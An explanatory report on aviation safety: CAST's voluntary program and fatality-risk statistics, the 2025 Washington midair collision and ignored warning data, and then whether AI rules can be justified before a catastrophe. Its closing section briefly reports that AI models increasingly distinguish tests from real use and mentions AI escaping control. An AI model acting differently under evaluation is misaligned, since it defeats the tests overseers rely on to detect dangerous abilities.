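In the 30 months to January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people. In February 1997 President Clinton's White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security called for government and industry to work as partners to cut the fatal accident rate by 80 percent within ten years. That year the FAA, NASA, manufacturers, airlines and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a voluntary group that chooses safety measures by consensus.

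In June 2000, GAO told the House Subcommittee on Aviation that the fatal accident rate of large airlines had hardly changed in three decades, even though the 1990s had produced more than a thousand safety recommendations. GAO projected that if the rate stayed the same while traffic grew, fatal airline accidents would rise from about six a year to nine by 2007. The FAA and industry groups had often studied the same problems separately, and officials said such efforts usually failed when one group didn't coordinate with the others.

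### From accident reports to a plan

Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who worked with CAST for a decade, described its method in an article for the Flight Safety Foundation (2007). CAST has one chair from industry and one from government, and its members send officials senior enough to commit their organizations. Members can speak in confidence, and nobody may pass on sensitive data without the owner's permission. Once CAST agrees on a measure, it expects every member to support it.

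CAST began with the three kinds of accident that killed the most people: loss of control in flight, crashes during approach and landing, and controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working airplane into the ground without realizing it. For terrain crashes, a team of experts wrote out the sequence of events in ten well-documented accidents from several countries. They listed everything someone had done wrong or failed to do, including some problems the official investigators had not noted. They then proposed remedies for each problem, 106 in all, and rated how well each would work.

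Another team judged whether each measure was practical by considering whether the technology existed, who would pay, whether the measure would fit into normal operations, how long it would take and whether the public would accept it. The team also asked whether airlines could adopt it without "a lengthy regulatory process". They reduced the 106 measures to eight projects. The teams on approach and landing reduced 192 ideas to five projects. The teams on loss of control started with 292 ideas and grouped the best under aircraft design, company procedures and pilot training.

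A permanent measurement group ranks the projects and tracks their adoption. It scores past accidents by severity and estimates how much each project would have reduced the risk of each accident. In simplified form, if a project would have cut the chance of an accident by 60 percent and half the fleet has adopted it, the group can credit it with a 30 percent reduction so far.

By October 2007 CAST had completed 40 of its 65 projects. It estimated that the plan would cost industry and government $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million a year by reducing the average cost of accidents from $90 a flight to $32. The plan would have saved more than it cost even if the estimated saving was several times too high.

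### Counting deaths in planeloads

The White House commission had stated its goal in terms of fatal accidents, but CAST came to use fatality risk, the chance that a given person on a randomly chosen flight will die in an accident. CAST measures this risk in full planeload equivalents, counting each accident as the share of the people on board who die.

The statisticians Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang explained why in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). They compared a crash that kills all 18 people on board with one that kills 18 out of 104. The death toll is the same, but 86 people survive the second crash.

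18/18 + 18/104 = 1 + 0.17 = 1.17 full planeload equivalents

Fatality risk is the number of full planeloads of people killed in accidents, divided by the number of flights. According to *Fatality Risk Overview*, a presentation from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, US airlines had 77 accidents from 1987 to 2000 that killed someone or destroyed the airplane. The deaths were equivalent to 43.9 full planeloads in about 118 million departures.

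43.9 / 118 million ≈ 1 in 2.7 million

Loss of control in flight accounted for 60 percent of this risk and terrain crashes for 19 percent. The figures exclude hijackings, bombings, and deaths on the ground.

Fatality risk also falls when crashes become easier to survive. If better cabin materials let half the passengers escape a fire that would have killed them all, the crash counts as half a planeload of deaths instead of a full one, but it still counts as one fatal accident.

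### Terrain warnings, from crash to cockpit

CAST's Safety Enhancement 1 put a better terrain alarm in every airliner. The ground-proximity alarm that the FAA had required since the 1970s mainly senses the ground directly below the airplane, so it can give little warning of a steep slope ahead. On December 20, 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a ridge on its way into Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The newer alarm, the terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS), also detects terrain ahead by comparing the airplane's position with a stored map.

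*Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (Potter, 2006), a final report to CAST, describes how the NTSB asked the FAA to study the new device and to require it if it worked. Researchers at the Department of Transportation examined past terrain crashes and found that TAWS could have prevented 95 to 100 percent of them. The FAA issued a rule in March 2000 and gave airlines until March 2005 to equip their existing airplanes. CAST's plan also called for procedures telling crews how to respond to the warnings.

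As of May 2006, no US-registered airplane with TAWS had flown into terrain. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that no aircraft worldwide with a working TAWS had yet done so.

Pilots reported that the device gave warnings when they were in no danger, and the FAA found that crews were starting to discount them. According to FlightGlobal, some of the false alarms came from badly designed flight procedures and others from gaps in pilot training. CAST adopted two further measures, and reports of false alarms fell.

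TAWS, however, is an imperfect example of voluntary safety. SKYbrary's *SE001 DIP*, CAST's plan for the measure, lists the intended result as "A rule to require TAWS". The NTSB had also recommended the device in response to a fatal crash before CAST existed. But CAST helped build agreement on the rule, and airlines began installing TAWS before the FAA issued it.

### Did risk fall by 83 percent?

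As evidence for CAST, the FAA usually cites an 83 percent fall in the fatality risk on US airlines from 1998 to 2008. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements*, a page in an online aviation safety library, says CAST reported the same reduction by 2007 and attributes it to CAST's measures. Matthews's article put the reduction at 73 percent as of the end of the government's 2007 fiscal year.

The 73 percent figure came from a model. CAST's measurement group took the accidents of 1987 to 2000 and estimated how much of their risk the measures in place by 2007 would have removed. If the experts overrated a measure, the estimated risk would fall even if actual accidents didn't. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) gives the 83 percent figure without showing how it was calculated, so it could be a later version of this estimate or a count of actual losses.

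CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto*, which ranks accident types by risk, lists 65 accidents and 13.9 full planeload equivalents. As a rough check, the table compares these totals with those from the earlier period.

| | 1987–2000 | 2000–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents that killed someone or destroyed the airplane | 77 | 65 |
| Accidents per year | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Full planeload equivalents | 43.9 | 13.9 |
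| Full planeload equivalents per year | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Average share of people on board who died | 57% | 21% |

The yearly loss fell by 81 percent. If airlines made about 10 million flights a year in the later period, the risk per flight fell by about 84 percent. This drop is about the size of the FAA's figure but doesn't confirm it for the FAA's ten years, because the periods overlap in 2000 and the later one runs well past 2008.

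Accidents became only about half as frequent. More of the improvement came from a drop in the average share of people killed in each accident, from 57 to 21 percent. These totals therefore cannot show whether the industry met the commission's original goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 percent.

### How much credit CAST deserves

The FAA attributes the reduction to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities" (*Key Federal Aviation Administration Safety Programs*, 2016).

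The TAWS rule can explain only part of the decline. Terrain crashes made up 19 percent of the risk from 1987 to 2000, so even an alarm that prevented all of them would account for less than a quarter of the 83 percent reduction. In the late 1990s, another rule brought commuter flights in aircraft with 10 to 30 seats up to the standards of the major carriers. CAST's baseline included these flights, so that rule also contributed to the decline, though to an unknown extent.

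Chance probably made the 1987 to 1996 baseline look worse than the underlying risk. Barnett and Wang found that the risk per flight on the biggest established airlines was 1 in 6.5 million in that period, compared with 1 in 10.5 million in the previous decade, and that luck could explain the difference. A return to the earlier level would have cut the risk by 38 percent with no new safety measures. But luck cannot explain the whole decline, because airlines lost 14 full planeloads from 2000 to 2022, compared with the roughly 72 they would have lost at the pace of 1987 to 2000.

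Flying was also becoming safer elsewhere. According to MIT News, Barnett later found that the worldwide death rate halved, from one per 1.3 million boardings in 1988–1997 to one per 2.7 million in 1998–2007. If US airlines would have halved their risk anyway, CAST and other American efforts would account for only the further fall from 50 percent to 17 percent of the original level. That assumption favors skeptics of those efforts, because the US accident rate had been flat for decades. Some of the worldwide improvement may be due to CAST, since China committed to 27 of its measures and more than 12,000 pilots in the Americas received training based on its work.

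The best evidence for CAST is that risk fell sharply in the kinds of accident it targeted. Loss of control and terrain crashes killed the equivalent of 2.5 planeloads of people a year from 1987 to 2000. All accidents combined killed the equivalent of 0.6 planeloads a year from 2000 to 2022, so the toll from these two kinds must have fallen by at least 76 percent. But better airplanes and the TAWS rule reduced the same accidents.

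CAST could have made its own contribution easier to estimate. In 2000 GAO reviewed five teams that had begun carrying out measures under the FAA's Safer Skies program, which included CAST. Only the team on engine failures had a numerical way to tell whether its measures were working. GAO pointed out that fatal airline accidents were too rare to be used to judge individual measures, so the teams would need to track less serious events.

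### The next goal and the new team

Once its biggest problems had been reduced, CAST had fewer obvious targets. In the ranking for 2000 to 2022, failures of aircraft systems or structure other than the engines were the leading source of fatality risk, followed by loss of control and terrain crashes. This ranking uses different categories from the earlier one, so the order may have changed partly because of how analysts classified the accidents.

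In 2011 CAST adopted a goal of halving fatality risk again. An airline executive who co-chaired it said in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety News* (2011) that this meant "basically" comparing the numbers for 2010 with those for 2025. FlightGlobal gave the target as a drop from one chance of death in 113 million flights to one in 225 million. Those figures seem to understate the risk about tenfold, since the federal government's published goal for September 2025 was fewer than 4.4 deaths per 100 million people on board, or about one in 23 million.

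US airlines almost certainly missed the target of fewer than 4.4 deaths per 100 million people carried in fiscal year 2025. The midair collision near Washington that January killed 64 people on an airliner, according to AirAdvisor's *Air Traffic Fatalities Statistics*. To meet the target, airlines would have had to carry about 1.45 billion people that fiscal year, and they carry roughly a billion. But crashes are so rare that differences between single years are mostly luck. The Department of Transportation's *FY 2026 Performance Plan* (2025) gives a rate of zero for the previous fiscal year, and the average over the two years would have been about 3.2, which is within the target.

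By then CAST was becoming part of a larger body, the US Aviation Safety Team, which the FAA's *National Aviation Safety Plan* (2025) dates to June 2024. The new team combines CAST with the equivalent teams for private flying and helicopters and with the program through which airlines share flight data. In March 2026 officials announced that the drone safety team had joined too, according to Commercial UAV News' *The New Drone Safety Team*.

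USAST's *Welcome to the U.S. Aviation Safety Team* explains that risks increasingly cross the boundaries between these parts of aviation. A collision between an airliner and a helicopter, for example, concerns two of the old teams. The new body keeps a single registry of national safety issues and expects that sharing more data will make it faster to identify the most important ones. VAI (2026), a helicopter industry association, reported that USAST was still holding meetings in July 2026.

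### Why companies volunteer

A crash at one airline can hurt its competitors. Barnett and Wang noted that ticket sales for flights on DC-10s fell by 36 percent in the two weeks after a United DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989. Other airlines that flew the DC-10 therefore had reason to worry about United's safety as well as their own.

Confidentiality lowers the risk that an airline will face bad publicity or a penalty for admitting a problem. CAST's members control the data they bring, and the FAA generally doesn't punish honest mistakes that airline employees report through its voluntary programs.

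The possibility of a rule also encourages companies to act, since an airline that expects the FAA to require a device loses little by installing it early. Even without a specific rule, scheduled airlines must consider the risks CAST identifies, though they need not adopt its remedies. Since 2018 the FAA has required these airlines to have a formal system for managing safety risks, and its inspectors check whether they have considered CAST's risks. If an airline hasn't, the inspectors can inspect it more often.

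Voluntary measures can also be much faster. Peggy Gilligan, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, told FlightGlobal that CAST could go from discovering a problem to a targeted fix in about three months, whereas a major FAA rule usually takes years. CAST can change a measure later without starting a new rulemaking.

### What consensus leaves out

The need for consensus gives the industry something close to a veto. CAST's members commit only to measures they have agreed on, and its teams screen out those that nobody will finance. Matthews defended this, arguing that the rejected measures would have cost a great deal and added little safety. That is plausible, since the teams had started with hundreds of ideas of very different quality. But the companies that would have had to pay helped make those judgments, and the confidentiality that encourages frank discussion also makes them hard for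 outsiders to check.

An airline can also drop a voluntary measure or never finish adopting it, much as McDonnell Douglas failed to keep its promise about the DC-10 cargo door. CAST tracks adoption partly to avoid such failures, but in 2000 GAO found the tracking system too vague about deadlines and commitments to show whether members were keeping their promises.

Voluntary action could fail when it was expensive. The FAA's December 2011 pilot-rest rule excluded cargo airlines because covering them would have cost up to $300 million over ten years. Transportation secretary Ray LaHood urged cargo executives to follow the new limits anyway, but none had agreed by October 2012, according to Claims Journal.

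Cargo airlines had few of the incentives that make CAST work. They have less to fear from a competitor's accident because they don't depend on passengers, who may refuse to fly after a crash. The FAA had just exempted these companies, so they had little reason to expect a rule soon. Any airline that volunteered alone would have needed more pilots for the same flights, while its competitors kept their old schedules.

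The FAA's own estimates put the cost of covering cargo pilots far above the benefit, so the cargo airlines' refusal does not show that they passed up a worthwhile change. But if the pilots' union was right that cost should not decide the matter, only a rule or an act of Congress could have made the airlines cover them.

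## Why did warning data not prevent the 2025 collision over Washington?

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. Federal records already showed thousands of close encounters between helicopters and airliners around the airport, and the airport's controllers had proposed moving the helicopter route away from where the collision later happened. The Army lacked data it should have collected. The FAA had plenty of data but did not analyze them properly or act on the controllers' warnings.

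### How data are meant to reveal an accident in advance

Airlines learn about their own close calls mainly from software that checks each flight's recorded data for warning signs, such as an approach flown too fast, and from pilots' voluntary reports about what went wrong. By May 2008, 20 US airlines routinely analyzed flight data and 61 had programs for acting on pilots' reports, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. But an airline had no good way to tell whether other airlines had the same problems.

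In October 2007, the FAA and the industry launched a shared database, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), to fill that gap. A contractor, the MITRE Corporation, removes identifying details from the airlines' data, combines them with radar, weather and airport records, and shows each airline how it compares with the rest. AeroSafety World (2009) reported that ASIAS had grown from seven airlines to 22. By 2024 it had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines and 15 helicopter organizations, but the Army was not one of them.

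According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ASIAS analysts monitor known risks, look for new ones and carry out special studies. To monitor a known risk, they choose a precursor and count how often it occurs. FAA's *AVS Research Strategic Guidance 2021* (2022) lists midair collision among the risks that ASIAS tracks. An obvious precursor to a midair collision is a TCAS alert. TCAS warns airline pilots of nearby aircraft and, if the danger grows, issues instructions to climb or descend.

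Counting precursors works only for dangers that someone has already defined. Machine learning can help with the rest. Experts can sort some pilots' reports by type, and researchers can then use those to train software to sort the others. An early version recognized 23 of the 32 standard types of event, according to FlightGlobal. Software can also learn what ordinary flights look like and flag those that differ, without a list of dangers. Analysts must still decide whether an unusual flight was dangerous, and this method can miss a danger that has become routine.

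The FAA also has a program called ARIA that searches radar data for risky encounters. It examines airborne aircraft less than 8.33 nautical miles apart and scores each encounter by how close the aircraft are, how close they are likely to get and how fast they are converging. FAA staff then review the riskiest.

Such data have led to fixes without an accident happening first. ASIAS analysts studied cases in which TCAS ordered pilots to maneuver when safety was not at stake. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that CAST, the voluntary government-industry team, responded with measures to keep traffic farther apart in particular places and to adjust the TCAS software. Nobody can say whether these measures prevented a collision, but pilots who get fewer needless alerts are probably more likely to trust the real ones.

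### Seventy-five feet

Helicopters passing Reagan National used Route 4, which followed the east bank of the Potomac River at a maximum of 200 feet. Airplanes landing on runway 33 crossed above this route. A helicopter at 200 feet over the bank would pass about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal glide path, and even closer if it strayed over the water.

The FAA had not designed its helicopter routes to keep helicopters apart from airplanes. Controllers relied instead on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it.

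On the night of the collision, one controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes. He asked the jet, arriving from Wichita, to switch from runway 1 to runway 33. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew that the jet was circling to runway 33, but poor radio reception cut out the word "circling". Five airplanes were approaching from the south in the dark. The Army instructor pilot said he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, but he had not positively identified the jet.

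Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet. One of the Army pilots pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the instruction. The jet's crew saw the helicopter only about one second before the aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

*Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the NTSB's final report, lists the FAA's failures first in its statement of probable cause. The agency had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, failed to review its routes and data regularly, and failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk. The air traffic system also relied too heavily on visual separation to keep traffic moving. The NTSB also cited the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the tower team's workload, and the Army's failure to teach its pilots how far off their altimeters could be. It listed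 poor data sharing as a contributing factor.

### What the records contained

The table shows what the main records held about helicopters and airplanes near Reagan National. Some of the periods end shortly after the collision.

| Record and period | Who had access | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA radar data, October 2021 to December 2024 | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS | 15,214 passes less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically |
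| A second FAA radar system, January 2018 to February 2025 | FAA air traffic staff | 348 encounters within 500 feet on Routes 1 and 4 |
| Airliners' flight data, 2021 to 2024 | Airlines (their own flights), ASIAS | 5,328 TCAS traffic alerts and 78 orders to maneuver |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines (their own reports), ASIAS | 85 close calls among 16,116 reports |
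| Controllers' mandatory reports, March 2013 to March 2024 | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS | 90 close calls among 172,518 reports |
| Army near-miss reports, October 2019 to February 2025 | Army | None near the airport |

The 15,214 passes were only 1.6 percent of the 944,179 commercial flights studied, and aircraft can safely pass within a mile of each other when the pilots can see the other aircraft. The 85 passes within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, about two a month, are a better sign of danger.

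The usual precursor, a TCAS order to maneuver, was misleading near Reagan National. TCAS gave 13.9 of these orders per 10,000 flights there, against a national average of 21.7, ranking the airport 114th out of 257. However, TCAS does not give them to a descending airplane below about 900 feet, because there would be too many false alarms near the ground. ASIAS had identified some risk around bridges farther up and down the river, but its measure could not detect the conflicts on the last part of the approach. The simpler traffic alerts continue at lower altitudes, but about half of the airliners using the airport were not set up to save them for analysis.

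The written reports mentioned the problem, but only about one in 1,900 mandatory reports concerned a close call with a helicopter. After the collision, the FAA used an artificial intelligence model to sort the reports and found several evasive maneuvers on approaches to runway 33. A similar search before the collision might have found the same pattern.

### Warnings from the tower

The helicopter chart began as a response to a near miss. In the 1980s, controllers cleared an airliner and a helicopter to take off from the airport at about the same time, and the airliner stopped on the grass near the river. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB recommended a chart of helicopter routes, and the FAA published one in 1986.

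In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area as the 2025 collision. Controllers at the airport formed a working group and proposed moving that part of Route 4 east, over a highway. Members raised the idea again in later years. One recalled hearing that the route had to stay "due to continuity of government operations or security". The NTSB could not obtain any written record of the requests or the FAA's answers.

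In 2022 the group tried something simpler. It used ARIA reports to choose three "hotspots" and asked the FAA to mark them on the helicopter chart so that pilots would take extra care there. The aircraft collided at one of them less than three years later. The FAA's charting office had refused the request because the agency used the term "hotspot" only for places on the ground. It did adopt changes to helicopter zone boundaries that the group had proposed in response to noise complaints.

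The controllers had warned about three specific places, and the collision happened at one of them, so hindsight is less of a problem here than with most neglected warnings.

The FAA's procedures also required a yearly review of every helicopter chart, but the agency could not document any for Washington. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testimony that contains the report's analysis, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) points out that these reviews would have been a chance to notice how close Route 4 was to the approach path.

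### Where the warnings stopped

Warning data can fail to prevent an accident because nobody collects, analyzes, shares or acts on them. All four failures occurred before the 2025 collision, but in different organizations.

The Army was mainly responsible for the failure to collect data. It had no program to monitor its helicopters' flight data, although Defense Department policy required one. An Army official testified that the Defense Secretary's office had declined to pay for it. Pilots in the brigade had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. Monitoring would probably have shown that helicopters often flew too high. Of 523 flights on the northern section of Route 4, 260 exceeded the altitude limit at some point.

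Another Army witness said pilots could reasonably expect an error of 50 or 70 feet not to "lead to a catastrophic event". That expectation was wrong because only 75 feet separated the route from the glide path, but the FAA's chart carried no warning of this. Several Army pilots told investigators they had assumed that staying below the published altitude kept them clear of airplanes.

The FAA had the data but did little analysis. Its air traffic staff did not routinely add up the close encounters in either radar system. ARIA flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none as a near midair collision, though pilots and controllers reported close calls during the same period. The reviewers looked mostly for broken rules, and under visual separation two aircraft can pass very close without breaking one. In 2022 the FAA introduced a way to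 study such encounters together, then withdrew it after three months for revision. At the NTSB's hearing, FAA officials acknowledged that their air traffic organization had missed the signs.

Warning data also did not reach people who could have used it. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet for American, did not have access to the FAA's radar counts and received ASIAS data three to six months late. PSA had not identified a heightened risk of hitting a helicopter. The Army did not join ASIAS or ask the FAA for data. When a helicopter without TCAS sets off an alert in an airliner, the helicopter's pilot may never know, and the FAA had no established process for telling the people involved. Homendy reports that one helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off alerts.

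The working group had already studied ARIA reports and told the FAA where the danger was. The evidence about Route 4 therefore points most strongly to a failure to act. Better analysis would have made the proposals harder to dismiss and might have persuaded officials who never heard from the controllers. The paperwork is missing, so it is unclear how far up the agency the request to move the route went, or whether anyone weighed it against the security concerns.

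Officials may also have taken comfort in the route's record. Helicopters had used the charted routes since 1986 without such a collision, but 39 quiet years are weak evidence of safety. If collisions happened on average once every 13 years, the chance of none in 39 years would be

e^(−39/13) = e^(−3) ≈ 5%

The record therefore could not rule out a collision rate as high as about one every 13 years, which would be intolerable at an airport used by airliners.

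The NTSB also criticized the culture of the FAA's air traffic organization. Controllers spoke of a "make it work" attitude to heavy traffic. Some staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one specialist would not talk to investigators until she had retired. The Army's own investigation, published in October 2026, found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management", according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026).

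### Eighteen years of advice on ADS-B In

ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, and ADS-B In lets other pilots see it in the cockpit. In October 2007 the FAA proposed to require only ADS-B Out, stating that it had not found ADS-B In necessary for safety or efficiency. The NTSB objected in February 2008 that ADS-B In would make "an immediate and substantial contribution to safety", especially near airports. Since January 2020, aircraft in the busiest airspace have had to broadcast their positions, with exceptions for some government flights, but they do not have to receive the positions of other aircraft.

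In 2012, Congress directed the FAA to begin a rulemaking that would require ADS-B In at crowded airports by 2020. In 2014, the FAA planned to propose the rule by 2018 and finish it in 2022. Congress repealed the requirement in 2018, before the FAA had proposed a rule.

After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to require ADS-B In on air tours and other for-hire flights. The FAA refused in 2023 and again on November 6, 2024, twelve weeks before the Washington collision, saying its existing requirements were adequate. The NTSB's recommendations did not cover scheduled airlines, so accepting them would not have put the equipment on the jet. The abandoned 2012 requirement might have done so, though a rule finished in 2022 could have given airlines until after January 2025 to comply.

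ADS-B In would probably have helped the jet's crew. TCAS announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision, while the crew were busy lining up with the runway. In an NTSB simulation, a system using ADS-B In gave its first warning 59 seconds before the collision, and the warning included the helicopter's direction, height and distance.

The helicopter was not broadcasting its position that night. The Army did not require it to do so on that flight, and an incorrect transponder setting would have prevented the broadcast anyway. Ground stations can relay radar positions to aircraft with ADS-B In, but the technology works best when every aircraft broadcasts.

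A newer collision-avoidance system might also have prevented the collision. The NTSB simulated one that could issue maneuver instructions at altitudes as low as 300 feet, well below the current limit, and found that it reduced the risk of a near midair collision by more than 90 percent. The FAA would first have to check that such instructions are safe so close to the ground.

### What changed afterwards

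The FAA restricted helicopters around the airport immediately after the collision. On March 11, 2025, the NTSB urgently recommended closing the dangerous section of Route 4 whenever planes were landing on runway 33. Three days later the FAA went further than the NTSB had asked and removed that section from its charts. By January 2026 it had decided to remove the rest of Route 4 and all of Route 6, and had created a new route with a defined width.

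In January 2026 the NTSB adopted 74 findings and 50 recommendations. Of the recommendations, 33 were for the FAA and eight for the Army, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The NTSB wants ADS-B In on every aircraft that must broadcast its position, a public database of close encounters, and prompt notice to everyone involved in such an encounter. It also asked the Army to start monitoring its helicopters' flight data.

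At the investigative hearing, a senior FAA air traffic official supported requiring ADS-B In wherever aircraft must broadcast their position, but the FAA has still not agreed to require it.

The House and Senate passed competing bills in response to the collision. The Senate's ROTOR Act focused on ADS-B and on when military aircraft may fly without broadcasting their position. The House's ALERT Act was broader and addressed more of the NTSB's recommendations. In July 2026, the NTSB urged lawmakers to reconcile the two bills (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*).

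On November 17, Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced a deal to require ADS-B In on airliners and other civilian aircraft. CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026) describes it as an agreement in principle covering crowded airspace. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the provisions on military aircraft were still unsettled. Cantwell wanted military aircraft to meet the same standards as all other aircraft in shared airspace.

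Cruz thought Congress could pass the bill by the end of the year (Funk, 2026, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*). Senator Jerry Moran was less sure and said it would not be a shock if the debate ran into 2027 (Daleo, 2026, *Congress’ ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says*). The collision had the qualities of a focusing event, with many victims and a remedy already on the market, but almost 22 months later it had not produced a law on ADS-B In.

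### Was this tombstone regulation?

The charge that the FAA acts only after people die is hard to rebut in the case of Route 4. The FAA learned of the danger from a near miss in 2013 but did not remove the route until 44 days after the 2025 collision killed 67 people. The usual explanations for delay do not apply, because moving a helicopter route takes a revised chart rather than a new rule, and the FAA did not have to put a value on the lives saved or ask airlines to buy anything. There may have been a good security reason to keep the route, but the FAA could still have stopped helicopters from using it while airplanes were landing on runway 33.

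The FAA regulates aviation but also runs the air traffic system, so the controllers were asking their own employer to admit that one of its routes was unsafe. The FAA had set up a separate office in 2004 to oversee its air traffic organization, but no one fixed the route.

ADS-B In is a weaker example. The FAA resisted it for years, but Congress shares the blame because it repealed its own requirement. Equipping thousands of aircraft would also cost far more than redrawing a chart, so the FAA had more reason to hesitate.

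The collision revealed a gap in the design of ASIAS, which was built around airlines. The danger in Washington involved an airline, the Army and the FAA's own controllers, and each had only part of the information or little reason to look for more. One collision cannot show that data-driven safety fails in general, because the accidents that such programs prevent cannot be counted.

The FAA has since used the same kinds of data to look for similar conflicts elsewhere. In April 2025 it published an analysis of helicopter routes at other US airports, and that November it completed a nationwide audit of its helicopter charts. It planned to finish updating the charts for Los Angeles, New York, Chicago and other areas by October 29, 2026. The FAA was acting before a collision in those places, but only because of the one in Washington.

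## Can AI rules be justified before the first catastrophe?

The FAA could base its fuel-tank rule on the rate of past explosions. Nobody can calculate such a rate for an AI catastrophe, since none has happened. Researchers worry about disasters such as terrorists using an AI model to design a deadlier virus, or AI systems that no one can bring back under control.

Opponents of early AI rules often cite a lack of evidence. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science" (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*).

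### What an empty record proves

Suppose a disaster has the same chance *p* of happening every year. The chance of ten years without one is (1 − *p*)^10. By the usual statistical convention, a record rules out any value of *p* that would have produced it less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value that ten quiet years leave standing is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

Ten years without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with a yearly chance of anywhere from zero to about 26 percent. Few people would believe the top of that range, but the record alone can't exclude it. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1 percent would take almost 300 years without a catastrophe.

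A decade without an AI catastrophe is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose an official thinks the yearly chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 percent or 1 in 10,000. Ten years would pass without one about 90 percent of the time in the first case and 99.9 percent in the second, so the official's confidence in the higher figure should fall only from 50 percent to 47.5 percent.

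Even this overstates what the record shows, because the formula assumes that every year repeats the same trial. Airlines flew much the same fuel tanks for decades, while AI companies replace their models every few months. Casper and colleagues point to the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before its fatal launch in 1986. Those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. By the same formula, nine successes are compatible with a 28 percent chance of failure per launch.

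Officials do have evidence other than accidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, describes laboratory tests that play a similar role to precursors in aviation. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But AI tests are harder to trust than the FAA's. Fuel vapor burns the same way in a laboratory as in an airplane, whereas AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability.

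### A break-even calculation

Analysts can apply the break-even method, which the FAA used for voice recorders, to an unknown probability. The numbers here are illustrative and describe no actual proposal. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of a disaster that would kill 100,000 people. At $13.7 million per death, the Department of Transportation's figure for 2024, the disaster would cost $1.37 trillion. The yearly chance at which the rule breaks even is

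cost / (share prevented × loss) = $1 billion / (0.5 × $1.37 trillion) ≈ 0.15%

The rule pays for itself if, without it, the disaster would happen more often than about once in 685 years, a yearly chance of about 0.15 percent. Officials only need to know whether the probability is above that level. They can't reject the rule just because no such disaster has happened, since it would take about 2,000 years without one to rule out a yearly chance of 0.15 percent.

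The calculation doesn't establish whether the real chance is above 0.15 percent or whether the rule would work. The table shows how the break-even chance changes if the rule is less effective or more expensive.

| Share of disasters prevented | Rule costs $1 billion a year | Rule costs $10 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 0.73% | 7.3% |
| 1% | 7.3% | 73% |

As with the fuel-tank rule, the result depends heavily on how effective an AI rule would be, which nobody has measured. For AI, there are also no past accidents to check an estimate against.

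The example also assumes that each year's spending protects people in that year. If the protection came ten years later, discounting at 7 percent would roughly double the break-even chance, to 0.29 percent.

A worthwhile rule could also seem wasteful for generations. If the yearly chance of disaster were exactly 0.15 percent, there would be about a 93 percent chance of no disaster in 50 years even without the rule. Voters would probably see $50 billion spent and no evidence that it had helped.

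### How much is worth spending?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), is the best-known attempt to calculate what AI safety is worth. It considers the risk that AI kills everyone. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head in the United States. If spending could remove the whole risk, it would be worth 5 to 6 percent of GDP a year for two decades.

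Since money might not remove the whole risk, Jones built a model in which spending becomes less effective as it grows. If a country spends a share *s* of its GDP each year for *T* years, the remaining risk is

*δ*₀ × [(1 − *φ*) + *φ*(1 − *ξ*)^(*sT*)]

Here *δ*₀ is the risk with no spending, *φ* is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and *ξ* is the fraction of that removable share that one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones's baseline sets *δ*₀ at 1 percent, *φ* and *ξ* at one-half, and the period at ten years. Optimal spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

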